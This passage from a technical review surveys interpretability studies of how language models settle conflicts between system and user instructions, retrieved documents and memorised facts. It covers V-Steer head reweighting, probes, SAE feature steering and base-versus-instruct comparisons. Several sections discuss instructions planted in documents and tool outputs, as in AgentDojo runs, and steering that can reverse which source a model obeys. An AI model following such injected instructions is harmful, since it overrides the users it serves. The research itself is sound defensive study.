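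Probes that predict which instruction wins improved quickly over the early layers and levelled off near layer 10. The directions for the three social conflicts resembled one another, but the direction for system–user conflicts was almost unrelated to them. This is evidence against a single authority signal that covers both kinds of conflict. However, the system–user prompts also placed the instructions in separate messages, and this formatting difference could explain why the directions differed.

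Zeng used logit attribution to calculate how much the words of each instruction added to the score of the model's first output token. The two contributions had opposite signs in 26% of system–user prompts and 16% of majority–minority prompts. Zeng treats opposite signs as the model detecting a conflict, but two instructions that favour different first words can push a score in opposite directions even if no part of the network detects the conflict.

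Llama followed the majority much more readily than it followed the system prompt, so Zeng tried to transfer that behavior to system–user conflicts with a steering vector. The vector was the average layer-12 MLP output for majority–minority prompts minus the average for system–user prompts. In the test, one instruction asked for fewer than 5 words about the capital of China and the other for more than 30. Adding the vector shortened the replies whichever instruction was in the system prompt.

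Zeng concludes that the vector strengthens instruction following regardless of role. But a vector that only shortens replies would give the same result, and in one of the two arrangements a random vector had a similar effect at high strength. The vector also comes from comparing two types of prompt rather than two outcomes, so there is no particular reason to expect it to encode the model's choice.

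### Changing what each instruction contributes

Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, change how much attention heads carry from each instruction to later tokens. Their method, V-Steer, has three steps:

1. Run the prompt once and identify the first token the model is about to produce.
2. For each head, calculate how much the system instruction and the user instruction each add to that token's score.
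3. In heads where the user instruction adds more, multiply the content carried from the system instruction by 3.5 and the content from the user instruction by 0.25.

If a head takes 2 points from the system instruction and 6 from the user's, the edit changes these to 7 and 1.5. The edit doesn't change the attention weights, so the rest of the prompt contributes as much to that head as before. It happens once, before the model starts writing, and hardly slows the model down.

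On a set of simple conflicts, V-Steer raised the share of replies that followed the system instruction from 6.8% to 83.5% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 10.1% to 74.2% for Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers also edited other sets of heads in Llama.

| Heads edited in Llama-3.1-8B | Followed the system instruction (%) | Repetitive output (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Those V-Steer selects | 83.5 | 0.02 |
| All heads | 83.9 | 0.29 |
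| A random half | 58.6 | 0.35 |
| Only those V-Steer leaves out | 5.4 | 0.38 |

The selected heads matter, since editing all the others had no benefit. Editing only the selected heads didn't make the model follow instructions any better than editing every head did, but fewer replies degenerated into repetition.

The selection of heads also favours those that write the next token. If the model is about to follow the user's instruction, step 2 looks for the heads through which that instruction supports the next token. Like the path patching that Jin and colleagues used, this could miss an earlier signal that selects which instruction to follow.

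In V-Steer, the researchers mark which text to strengthen and which to weaken, so the method doesn't rely on the model to identify which instruction has authority. They can therefore reverse the effect. When a CEO's instruction conflicted with an intern's, weakening the CEO's text reduced the share of Llama's replies that followed the CEO's instruction from 42.1% to 14.9%. Balp-Straffon and colleagues intended their average direction to favour the system prompt regardless of its content, but it did so for only some pairs.

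Marking the text precisely also limits the loss in general performance. A simpler version of V-Steer, which strengthens the whole system message and weakens the whole user message, including the question, lowered Llama's score on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, from 66.1% to 57.6%. Weakening the user message by a quarter instead of three quarters kept the score at 64.2%, and 60.6% of replies in the conflict test still followed the system instruction.

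Zeng and colleagues combined V-Steer with a written reminder of the hierarchy and tested the combination on IHEval, a broader benchmark of instruction conflicts. It raised Llama's score from 11.4 to 47.6, slightly above the 46.5 of a model trained to respect the hierarchy. The reminder alone raised Llama's score only to 14.4.

### Changed attention and the choice between instructions

*Diagnose, Localize, Align* (Wan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tries to find the layers that settle conflicts in multi-agent systems, where several copies of a model work together in different roles. The team paired each system prompt with two user messages, one compatible with it and one demanding the opposite. They then measured how each head's attention changed between the two runs in size, direction and distribution over tokens. The heads that changed most were concentrated in layers 19–23 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B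 and layers 18–22 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B.

Wan and colleagues conclude that these heads resolve the conflict, but their measurement shows only that attention differs when the user's message conflicts with the system prompt. A head's attention might differ because the words are different, because the head detects the contradiction, or because it helps determine which instruction the model follows. The comparison can't distinguish these possibilities because it doesn't take into account which instruction the model followed. Comparing conflicts where the model followed the system prompt with conflicts where it followed the user would relate attention more directly to the choice, though the result would still be a correlation.

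The team also trained only the attention weights of the selected layers, rewarding replies that kept to the agent's assigned role. They compared this with training randomly chosen layers. The table gives results for Llama in AutoGen, a multi-agent framework, on medical questions (MedQA) and difficult science questions (GPQA). Another language model rated role adherence from 1 to 5.

| Layers trained | MedQA accuracy (%) | MedQA role rating | GPQA accuracy (%) | GPQA role rating |
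|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.2 | 3.03 | 7.8 | 1.81 |
| Random | 31.3 | 3.30 | 11.7 | 2.21 |
| Selected | 34.8 | 3.69 | 12.1 | 2.66 |

Training the selected layers worked best on all four measures. But training random layers gave over 90% of the accuracy gain on GPQA and about 40–50% of the improvement in role ratings, so the comparison is weak evidence that the untrained model makes its choice in the selected layers.

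Four results on system–user conflicts in Llama-3.1-8B come from different depths.

| Study | Method | What happens | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng | Probe | Prediction of the winner levels off | about 10 |
| Balp-Straffon and colleagues | Steering | The average direction increases obedience to the system prompt | 12 |
| Wan and colleagues | Attention comparison | Attention changes most when instructions conflict | 18–22 |
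| Balp-Straffon and colleagues | Probe | Prediction of the winner peaks | 26 |

Steering worked at layer 12, well before the layers where attention changes and the probe peaks. Minder and colleagues' window for the instruction also began at layer 12 in the same model family. We would see this order if the model chose an instruction early and later heads carried it out. However, the main steering comparison used only layer 12, so we can't tell which other layers would work.

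### Reading the question and fetching the answer

When a user asks a question about a retrieved document, the user's message contains the instruction and the document contains the material for the answer. In *The Atlas of In-Context Learning*, Kahardipraja, Achtibat and colleagues (2025) looked for the attention heads responsible for handling each. They used relevance propagation, which starts from the answer's score and divides the credit backwards through the network. Unlike direct logit attribution, it includes effects that pass through later layers.

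They first compared questions with and without a false document, and identified 100 heads that contributed mainly when the answer came from the document and 100 that contributed mainly when it came from memory. Removing heads from either group damaged the corresponding kind of answer, while removing random heads made little difference.

Among the heads that use the prompt, those that get the most credit from the question's words are called "task heads", and those that get the most from the answer's words in the document are called "retrieval heads". In Llama-3.1-8B, credit from the question peaked in the middle layers and credit from the document's answer later. This order matches Minder and colleagues' finding that the instruction took effect before the answer arrived.

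The team tested both roles with interventions. They recorded the output of 40 task heads while the model read a question about one person's biography, such as the person's occupation. They then inserted this output into a run on someone else's biography, with no question in the prompt. Llama gave the matching fact about the new person with a score of 94.75%, compared with 18% when the output came from random heads. The inserted output must therefore have carried the question. It works like a selection signal, but it specifies which fact to retrieve, not which source to use.

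To test the retrieval heads, researchers hid a poem's title in a biography and increased the heads' attention to it. Llama scored 93.45% on copying the title, compared with 15.94% when they used random heads instead. The task heads were less general. The ones from the question-answering experiments didn't make the model translate, but a different set of 15 heads did.

### Tracing an answer to its source

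Retrieval heads can also be used to check where an answer came from. Kahardipraja and colleagues applied the logit lens to each retrieval head's output to measure how strongly it supported the first token of the answer. A linear probe trained on these scores then predicted whether the token came from the document or from the model's memory. The probe scored 0.94–0.98 in three models, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

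To find the passage, they gave each position in the document a score:

score(position) = sum over heads of [probe weight × support for the answer × attention to the position]

The highest-scoring position was correct in 97% of cases in Llama, 96% in Mistral and 84% in Gemma. Relevance propagation did better, at 96–99%, but needs an extra backward pass.

This method traces words that a model copies, but an instruction to answer in French usually contributes none of its own words to the reply, so the method wouldn't show which instruction the model obeyed. The study also tests only factual conflicts. Its documents contain false names and dates but no instructions, so the results don't show whether task heads would respond to an instruction in a document as they do to the user's question.

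### Instructions inside documents

Very few studies have traced, layer by layer, what happens when a document contains an instruction that conflicts with the user's request. Behavioural results suggest that an apparent preference for one source in a probing or patching experiment could instead be a preference for the latest text. When Laddha and colleagues tested conflicting lines from the user, a tool result and a saved note, Qwen3-14B followed the later line 89% of the time with its reasoning mode off. It followed the user over the tool result only 53% of the time.

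Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed evidence in *Readable Before Actionable*. They gave models the same sentence, such as "Calculate 24 plus 76", either as a request to carry out or as a note to summarise. Probes distinguished the two roles with a score of 0.92 in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, even when the link between role and quotation marks was reversed between training and testing. A classifier given only length, position, punctuation and similar features scored 0.51, close to guessing.

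In a separate test, the team patched Qwen's last-token vector between a request for a weather tool and a request for a calculator, exchanging only the part along the direction that distinguished instructions from data. At layers 8 to 16, this never changed which tool the model chose, although the role was already readable. At layers 18 to 22, it changed the choice 82–98% of the time.

The late effect is hard to interpret as a change of role because both prompts contained genuine user requests. If the direction encoded only the role, exchanging that part should have made little difference. By layer 18, the direction evidently also encoded information about which tool to use.

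Yu, Xing and colleagues also used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which models carry out tasks with tools and encounter unwanted instructions in outside text. They swapped the last token's vector between runs in which Qwen had followed such an instruction and runs in which it had not. The swap had the largest effect at layers 18–22, close to where Wan and colleagues saw attention change. But at that depth, the swap may have copied a nearly finished choice of action.

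Steering on AgentDojo also showed that a direction can distinguish two kinds of input without controlling the model's behavior. In a workplace-chat setting, Qwen followed the unwanted instruction in 34.6% of runs. Steering with the direction that distinguished instructions from data barely changed this rate. Steering with a direction found by comparing runs where Qwen followed the instruction with runs where it resisted lowered the rate to 21.2%. Directions of this second kind transferred poorly between sources, so one that worked for chat messages did little for saved notes.

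The tests of V-Steer on tool outputs give little evidence about whether it works there, because Llama could hardly do the tasks in that format. Its scores stayed near zero when the conflicting instruction was in a tool's output, but they were also only 7.9% and 0% on the same tasks when the instructions agreed. Following the right instruction therefore wouldn't have raised the scores much.

In *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) took runs where a model had dropped its assigned role and replaced the last token's vector with the average vector from runs where it had kept the role. When the conflicting instruction came directly from the user, this replacement took effect in roughly the final third of the network. When the instruction was inside retrieved text, the replacement changed at most 43.3% of outcomes in a set of 600 prompts, and a random vector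 changed just as many.

A smaller test suggests that the choice of replacement vector caused this failure. On 44 prompts with instructions in retrieved text, an average vector from similar prompts changed 7–16% of outcomes, while a vector from the direct conflicts changed 95.5% at layer 24 of 36. Replacing the vector at that layer gives some control over the outcome, but the experiment doesn't show where the model first treats a sentence in a document as an instruction.

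## Comparing models before and after post-training

Pretraining teaches a language model to continue text and produces a base model. Post-training is all the training after that, including instruction tuning, which teaches the model to carry out requests. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains it to reproduce example replies. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of replies to the same prompt and makes the preferred reply more likely relative to the other. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning, has the model answer the same question several times, scores each answer, and makes the above-average ones more likely.

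Researchers often want to use a switch point found in one version of a model in another version, but this works only if training leaves the relevant parts in place. Minder and colleagues' one-dimensional signal controlled instruct models they hadn't fine-tuned, but barely controlled fine-tuned base models.

### Short false claims lose influence

*Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) compares the base and instruct versions of three models, using 764 to 870 prompts from the dataset behind JuICE. Some prompts state a falsehood in one sentence, such as "Lionel Messi plays the sport of basketball", and others elaborate on it in a fluent passage. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which each model gave the false answer.

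| Model | Short claim, base | Short claim, instruct | Passage, base | Passage, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 67.5 | 26.3 | 98.3 | 95.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 64.5 | 22.0 | 100.0 | 87.8 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 87.0 | 36.9 | 99.7 | 99.2 |

Instruction tuning made the models follow short claims in the prompt less closely, contrary to what one might expect, and had little effect on their use of passages. Pandere and colleagues conclude that tuning makes models discount unsupported contradictions. But the short prompts, like Ortu and colleagues', end by repeating the false sentence up to the missing word, so a base model may only be completing the repetition. Training that made models less prone to repeat text would lower the rate of false answers without changing which source they favour. The passages, like the coherent prompts used to test JuICE, also repeat the false answer, so their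 influence may not come from fluency.

The prompts had no chat formatting either, although people mostly use instruct models in chat. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) show that the format can change the comparison. They gave base and tuned versions of six models multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong option, such as "I think the answer is B". In chat format, tuning seemed to make four of the six follow hints more often, mainly because most of the base models could hardly answer questions in that format. In plain text, the increase disappeared or reversed in three of those four. Four of the six tuned models followed hints significantly less in plain text than their base versions did, the same direction as Pandere and colleagues' result.

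The same team then fine-tuned the Llama-3.1-8B base model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples without hints. In chat format, the model began to follow hints at least as often as a version fine-tuned on 939,000 examples. The low rates for instruct models in the table may therefore not hold in chat format.

The training data could explain a shift towards memory. *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) found that few examples in three instruction-tuning datasets depend on text the user supplies. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) cites earlier work in which fine-tuning a model on answers it already knew made it rely more on memory.

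Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control*, measured a similar shift in on-policy distillation, in which a small model writes answers and a larger one supplies corrections at each step. After this training, Qwen3-4B answered more questions about scientific papers correctly (52.4%, up from 49.0%), but its accuracy on papers edited to support a different answer fell from 44.5% to 39.2%. Among questions the model had answered correctly from the original paper, the share on which it kept that answer after the edit rose from 20.1% to 35.8%. The rise was about 20 percentage points for the answers the model had most strongly favoured without the paper before distillation, and about 5 for those it had favoured least. Showing the larger model the exact words that settled each question during training reduced the share of kept answers to 14.8%, so distillation doesn't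 have to increase reliance on memory.

Training also affects which kinds of text a model uses. Wangsajaya, Yu and Augenstein (2026) found in *Emergence of Context Characteristics Sensitivity in Large Language Models* that SFT made four Llama and OLMo models more likely to use text that was fluent and shared words with the question. DPO strengthened or reversed these preferences, depending on which replies it rewarded. The preference for fluency is consistent with the lasting influence of the passages in the table. However, SFT also made the models favour shorter texts, which does not fit that result because the passages are longer than the one-sentence claims.

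### The same heads with different weights

Pandere and colleagues ranked attention heads by how much a small change in a head's output would shift the gap between the context answer and the memory answer. They then compared the top ten in the base and instruct versions with a measure called the Jaccard index:

overlap = heads on both lists / heads on at least one list

The overlap is the number of shared heads divided by the number of different heads across both lists, so eight shared heads give 8/12 = 0.67 and nine give 9/11 = 0.82. Two random lists would rarely share more than one head. The overlap, averaged over context heads and memory heads, was 0.74 in Llama, 0.60 in Qwen and 0.82 in Gemma. The important heads also stayed at about the same depth. Their median layer went from 24 to 22 of 28 in Llama and from 32 to 31 of 36 in Qwen, and stayed at 28 of 34 in Gemma.

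The team also replaced the output of five top-ranked context heads with its average, and did the same to ten random sets of five heads from the upper half of each network. The table gives the change in false answers on short claims, in percentage points.

| Model | Base: context heads | Base: random heads | Instruct: context heads | Instruct: random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | −31 | 0 | −10 | −1 |
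| Qwen-2.5-3B | −41 | −3 | −12 | +2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | −83 | 0 | −34 | 0 |

Context heads seem about as important after tuning as before. The drop in false answers looks much smaller in the instruct models, but they gave fewer false answers to begin with. As a share of each model's original false answers, the drops are similar: 46% and 38% in Llama, 64% and 55% in Qwen, and 95% and 92% in Gemma.

Pandere and colleagues call this "gating", meaning that tuning reweights existing heads. In "rewiring", a largely new set of heads takes over. They decided in advance to count an overlap above 0.6 as high and one below 0.3 as low. The connections between components changed more than the heads did. For the 50 most important connections, the overlap was 0.61 in Llama, 0.54 in Gemma and 0.39 in Qwen. The team's rule for choosing between gating and rewiring considers only the heads, so a model that kept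 its heads but changed nearly all the connections between them would still count as gated.

Earlier studies of fine-tuning found both patterns. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) identified 72 heads that Llama-7B uses to recall which object is in which box. Two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic did this task with 82% accuracy, up from 66%. They still reached 72–73% using only the original 72 heads, but the full set of heads involved had grown to about 175. In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained models on arithmetic they had been bad at, and the connections between components changed two to three times as much as the components did. Fine-tuning may preserve more of the original mechanism when the base model can already do the task, as it can when choosing between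 a remembered fact and a stated one.

"Reweighting" describes the pattern but doesn't explain why false answers fell by 41 to 50 points. Pandere and colleagues scored each head's balance between the two answers from −1 (purely memory) to +1 (purely context). Tuning shifted the score by less than 0.05 on average, and the score changed sign in only two or three heads per model.

The cause may lie in what the attention heads receive from earlier layers. Gupta, Zhang and Jin found that, in three models, replacing the outputs of eight heads with their outputs from a run without the hint reversed 69–92% of the answers that hints had changed. But when they copied the base model's weights for such heads into the tuned model, it followed hints about as often as before. They copied only the weights that determine where a head attends and how it writes its output.

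Changing attention in earlier layers had a larger effect. In two model families, swapping attention patterns in six middle layers between the versions before and after the final reinforcement-learning stage moved the influence of a suggested answer 61–73% of the way to the other version's level. Changes in earlier layers can therefore alter how strongly the late heads respond while the heads themselves remain in place. However, this swap compared two stages of post-training, and no one has tried it between base and instruct models on conflicts with a stated fact.

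### Overlap between unrelated tasks

A high overlap would mean less if the same heads were important for every task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compared the components that five models used for six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and science questions. With one common method, the average overlap between different tasks was 0.56. Removing another task's components reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points less than removing the task's own. For the same task, the components identified by this method and by a second one overlapped by just 0.23.

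The 0.56 isn't directly comparable with Pandere and colleagues' figures because it includes MLPs, which made up 14 of the 17 components that all six tasks shared in Llama-3.2-3B. But it shows that random heads are too weak a baseline. A better control would measure the overlap between the conflict heads and the heads for an unrelated task in the same model.

*Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, by Prakhar Gupta and Vaibhav Gupta, includes such a control. They removed each head in turn and listed the eight whose removal most affected how the model handled conflicts. After six kinds of further training, seven or eight of the heads listed for Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has 336, were the same as in the starting model. A task that required only recall shared none of these heads.

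Removing the conflict heads lowered the relevant answer's lead by 6.76 points on conflicts but by 0.35 on recall. Removing the recall heads lowered it by 6.79 on recall and 1.90 on conflicts. The conflict heads are therefore not just heads that every task needs, though one control task can't show how specialised they are.

The two studies also differ on where the heads are, even though both used the instruct version of Qwen2.5-3B and prompts that state a falsehood and then repeat the unfinished sentence. Gupta and Gupta's eight heads lie in layers 5 to 24, while the median layer in Pandere and colleagues' list is 31. One method removes a head completely, and the other estimates the effect of a small change. Each method gives a stable list before and after training, but either list may be incomplete.

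### Nine training recipes from one checkpoint

Gupta and Gupta trained the instruct version of Qwen2.5-1.5B in nine ways: five with GRPO, three with SFT and one with DPO. They tested the resulting models on 1,089 CounterFact facts that the starting model could recall, putting a false sentence in the prompt. The table gives context answers as a percentage of all answers that matched either source.

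| Further training | Context answers (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 55.8 |
| GRPO, five variants | 56.3–59.5 |
| SFT without conflicts | 58.3 |
| SFT with conflicts, ordinary questions and irrelevant passages | 60.2 |
| SFT with 78% conflicts | 62.0 |
| DPO on pairs that prefer the context answer | 64.6 |

The GRPO gains were not reliable. Two variants improved by an average of 0.6 and 1.7 points over four training runs each, and both ranges included zero. DPO raised context answers from 58.6% to 96.4% on ConFiQA, the dataset that supplied its training pairs. Four other models reached 94–98% on ConFiQA. On FaithEval, a third dataset, the rise was only from 68.4% to 71.6%. The near-perfect score therefore depends heavily on testing with material like the training data.

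The comparison doesn't rank the three algorithms, because they also differed in data and amount of training. Four of the five GRPO variants trained on ordinary questions whose reward did not depend on resolving a conflict, and they improved at those questions. GRPO also learns nothing from a question when all the model's attempts get the same score, since none is above average, and this happened for 61.3% of the training questions. Gupta and Gupta trained the model on 200 supervised examples first, but the share stayed at about 62%, and GRPO then added only 0.1 points.

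A controlled experiment with small puzzle-playing models suggests that GRPO can make models either more or less likely to switch away from a familiar tool. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) trained models on games in which the familiar tool usually works but sometimes stops working permanently. After GRPO, the models switched tools more often where switching was the better choice and less often where it wasn't. When the training games had rarely shown a timely switch, GRPO made switching even rarer.

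Whether a run learned to switch depended on how many groups of attempts were expected to include a successful switch. With about 35 such groups, half of the runs learned to switch. In one condition where no run had learned to switch, 15 of 20 runs did with four to eight times as much training. Gupta and Gupta's small effects may therefore be due more to having too few of these groups than to a limit of GRPO.

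### A direction estimated before training

Gupta and Gupta also looked for a direction in the residual stream. Before any further training, they took the last token's average vector at layer 21 of 28 on prompts where the model gave the context answer, and subtracted the average for prompts where it gave the memory answer. They repeated the calculation in four of the trained versions and found that the direction hardly changed, with similarities of 0.915 to 0.984 (1 means parallel). During one DPO run, context answers rose from 57.7% to 93.2% in the first fifth of training, while the direction stayed almost the same.

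Adding the direction to the untrained 1.5B model reproduced part of DPO's effect. On 137 ConFiQA questions, context answers rose from 46.7% to 56.9%, compared with 75.9% after DPO:

share recovered = (56.9 − 46.7) / (75.9 − 46.7) = 35%

Stronger steering recovered 40%, but its effect on the model's other predictions exceeded the team's limit. The 35% corresponds to 14 more context answers, and no question changed the other way. Rewording the prompt to present the passage as someone's opinion and ask what that person thinks gave 55.5%, nearly as much as steering.

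The team then subtracted the direction from the trained models and compared the result with subtracting a random direction of the same size.

| Trained model | Layer | Context answers, random direction (%) | Context answers, estimated direction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, SFT with conflicts | 21 | 67.2 | 26.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, DPO | 21 | 70.1 | 42.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, DPO | 22 | 65.5 | 49.3 |
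| Qwen2.5-7B, DPO | 18 | 70.1 | 52.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, DPO | 15 | 79.2 | 59.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, DPO | 21 | 79.8 | 78.0 |

Context answers in the trained models evidently still depend on a direction the starting model already had. It is less clear whether training produced its gains by strengthening that direction. Subtracting it took both 1.5B models below the starting model's 46.7%, so the subtraction did more than undo the training. It would probably also lower context answers in a model that hadn't had this training.

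The Llama rows also show that layer numbers don't carry over between families. Subtraction at layer 21 worked in Qwen2.5-1.5B but had no clear effect in Llama, which also has 28 layers. Subtraction at layer 15 worked well in Llama. The later heads in Llama may already have read the signal by layer 21, although Gupta and Gupta didn't test this.

Their starting model was already instruction-tuned, so the results don't show whether the direction exists in the base model. Some directions do change during instruction tuning. Du, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* that a direction separating true from false statements in the Llama-3.1-8B base model worked almost equally well in the instruct version, but a direction for refusing requests did not. Adding the base model's refusal direction to the instruct model made it refuse only 8% of harmless requests, compared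 with 100% for the instruct model's own direction.

### A denominator that changes with the intervention

Many studies report context answers as a share of the answers that match either source, which can hide an intervention's effect. Suppose a model gives 70 context answers and 30 memory answers on 100 prompts, and steering changes this to 42 context answers, 18 memory answers and 40 that match neither. The share is 70% both times (70/100 and 42/60), even though the model gives 28 fewer context answers after steering.

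Gupta and Gupta encountered this problem themselves. After they subtracted the direction from the 1.5B DPO model, 41% of answers didn't clearly favour either source, compared with 27% for a random direction. The set of test questions can also change if the intervention is already active when researchers determine which facts the model knows. Gupta and Gupta therefore chose the questions before intervening and counted context answers as a share of all the questions. This changed one estimated reduction from 4.0 to 16.2 percentage points. The problem can also exaggerate an effect, as it did when Dotsinski and colleagues left out answers that matched neither source.

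Even with a fixed denominator, the rate of context answers depends on how replies are scored. Gupta and Gupta's program looked for the answer's words anywhere in the reply, so it could count an answer the model mentioned but didn't endorse. When a larger model judged a sample of replies instead, DPO still raised the share of context answers on ConFiQA from 46% to 70%.

### Answers that follow long reasoning

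The evidence on conflict heads before and after training comes mostly from models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters that gave short factual answers straight after the prompt. Pandere and colleagues required each answer to be a single token, which removed all questions about authors and company founders. For Llama and Qwen, 532 of the 764 remaining prompts were about athletes' sports, so some of the shared heads may specialise in sports, as Yu and colleagues' memory head specialised in places.

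Many current models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and that text becomes another source. Li, Shi and Li (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence*, had models reason from one version of a document, then replaced it with a version that supported a different answer. When the models continued from their old reasoning, they repeated its outdated conclusion in 66–87% of cases. They followed the current document more often when a new request gave the same reasoning first and the document last. On one dataset, this raised gpt-oss-20b's rate from 24% to 78%. In two of the three models tested both ways, input order explained most of the difference.

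A model that reasons first may choose between conflicting sources while writing its reasoning, many tokens before the answer, and then copy its conclusion into the answer. The heads and directions that matter at the end of the prompt might then affect only how the reasoning begins. Neither Pandere and colleagues nor Gupta and Gupta tested this case. Researchers would have to compare the model before and after post-training at the token where it first commits to a source in its reasoning, and the position of that token can vary from reply to reply.

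## Testing switch points as targets for robustness and honesty

Many studies that locate a source conflict also propose a way to control it. A method that works in one experiment may still fail on other conflicts, damage the model or push it towards the wrong source. Researchers can now move a large share of answers towards either source, but some of their methods barely outperform ordinary training or adding a few examples to the prompt. Most also do not determine which source the model should trust.

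### What a remedy has to pass

A large enough change to a model's activations will often change its answer, so a changed answer is weak evidence that the researchers chose a good site. They need to compare the effect with that of changing the activations along a random direction or at randomly chosen layers or heads. They also need to compare the method with a written instruction, examples in the prompt or ordinary training, since any of these may be simpler and work as well.

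The method should also work on conflicts unlike those used to build it. DPO's large gains, by contrast, shrank sharply on other datasets. The model should keep its other abilities and still write coherent text, because Balp-Straffon and colleagues found that repetition loops can be mistaken for obedience.

The hardest test is whether the model uses the source that is correct in each case, which a method can fail even if it passes all the other tests.

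### Editing sparse features

*Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering* (Zhao, Devoto and colleagues, 2025) introduced SpARE, which steers a model using a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned set. If each feature represents one thing, researchers can change which source the model chooses without disturbing the other information in the activation.

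SpARE groups conflicting prompts by whether the model followed the passage or its memory, then keeps the features whose activity was most informative about which source the model followed. To steer the model towards memory, it removes features typical of answers from the passage and adds features typical of answers from memory, in each case only up to the feature's usual level.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a context feature averages 4 when the model follows the passage, and a memory feature averages 5 when it follows memory. On the current prompt they stand at 3 and 1. SpARE can remove at most the 3 that are there, and it adds the 4 that are missing:

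change = −3 × (context feature) + 4 × (memory feature)

It multiplies this change by a chosen strength and adds the result to the last prompt token's vector. The team chose the settings on development data and edited layers 13–16 in Llama 3 8B and two groups of layers between 23 and 31 in Gemma-2-9B. The table gives the percentage of answers that matched the desired source on NQSwap. "Examples" means a few solved conflicts, included in the prompt, that show the desired choice.

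| Model | Memory: no control | Examples | SpARE | Context: no control | Examples | SpARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 26.6 | 43.7 | 47.5 | 42.7 | 73.4 | 77.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | 22.2 | 31.7 | 43.8 | 41.7 | 63.3 | 69.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 26.3 | 43.1 | 44.1 | 46.0 | 70.2 | 73.8 |

SpARE works in both directions. The examples achieve most of the same gain in five of the six comparisons, but they are less reliable. On a second dataset, MacNoise, examples of following the passage cut Llama 3's context-based answers from 69.4% to 51.8%, while SpARE raised them to 92.2%.

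The method depends on balancing the removal of some features with the addition of others. When the team only removed features, the models gave neither answer on any question. When they only added features, the results were worse than with no steering at all. This suggests that the added features don't work as a simple switch, because adding them should then have been enough to move answers the right way.

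### Fewer features and smaller side effects

In *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that strengthening one well-chosen feature could work better than strengthening all the features that SpARE's selection method picked out. Some features with a strong statistical link to context answers had little effect when the team strengthened them. Their own method looks for features on which others converge:

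1. In each layer, take the ten features most closely associated with context answers.
2. Strengthen each one alone and record which features in the same and later layers become more active.
3. Rank the features by how many others activate them, and test the top-ranked ones individually on 200 questions.
4. Find the layer with the most effective feature, then steer the top-ranked features in that layer and the layers before it.

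This leaves 8 to 15 features per model. The most effective ones were in layer 28 of 42 in Gemma-2-9B, layer 18 of 32 in Llama-3-8B and layer 23 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B. The sparse autoencoders for the two Llama models came from different developers, which may partly explain why the layers differ.

The team tested each model on conflicts where it had originally kept its memory answer, so the unsteered scores in the first column are near zero by design. The other columns show side effects and transfer to FaithEval, whose false passages are more elaborate than passages with one swapped name. GSM8K is a set of school maths problems. All figures are percentages and were measured with the settings chosen on NQSwap.

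| Model | Steering | Conflicts changed to the context answer | Correct without a conflict | FaithEval | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | None | 0.3 | 99.8 | 51.7 | 38.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | SpARE | 68.8 | 88.2 | 22.4 | 32.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | Key paths | 72.8 | 95.0 | 58.1 | 33.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 0.0 | 99.0 | 48.0 | 40.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SpARE | 48.8 | 84.5 | 13.1 | 36.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Key paths | 50.7 | 98.0 | 60.9 | 38.8 |
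| Gemma-2-9B | None | 0.7 | 100.0 | 52.0 | 62.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | SpARE | 69.5 | 76.8 | 50.6 | 55.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Key paths | 79.3 | 99.2 | 60.5 | 61.6 |

On FaithEval, using SpARE to steer the two Llama models towards the passage made them far less likely to give the passage's answer, which is a serious problem for the method. Key-path steering raised the FaithEval score in all three models and did less damage than SpARE when the sources didn't conflict, but it still lowered Llama-3-8B's maths score by about 5 points.

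Steering only the last prompt token had little effect on MMLU scores with either method. When the team steered every token, SpARE's scores fell to between 23% and 30%, close to guessing, and the models wrote fragments of web addresses. With key-path steering, scores stayed at 60–67%.

Zhang and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 18% over SpARE, but over half of it comes from Gemma on MacNoise, where SpARE did unusually badly. In-context examples looked much weaker in this test than in SpARE's own tests, changing only 14–23% of the NQSwap conflicts. One likely reason is that the test contained only questions that the model had already answered contrary to the passage.

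### One direction for many tasks

In *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026) use a simpler intervention. They run each question with and without a contradicting passage and average the last token's activations in each condition. They choose the layer where the two averages point in the most different directions, excluding the final layer if the gap there only reflects the finished answer. The steering vector is the difference between the averages.

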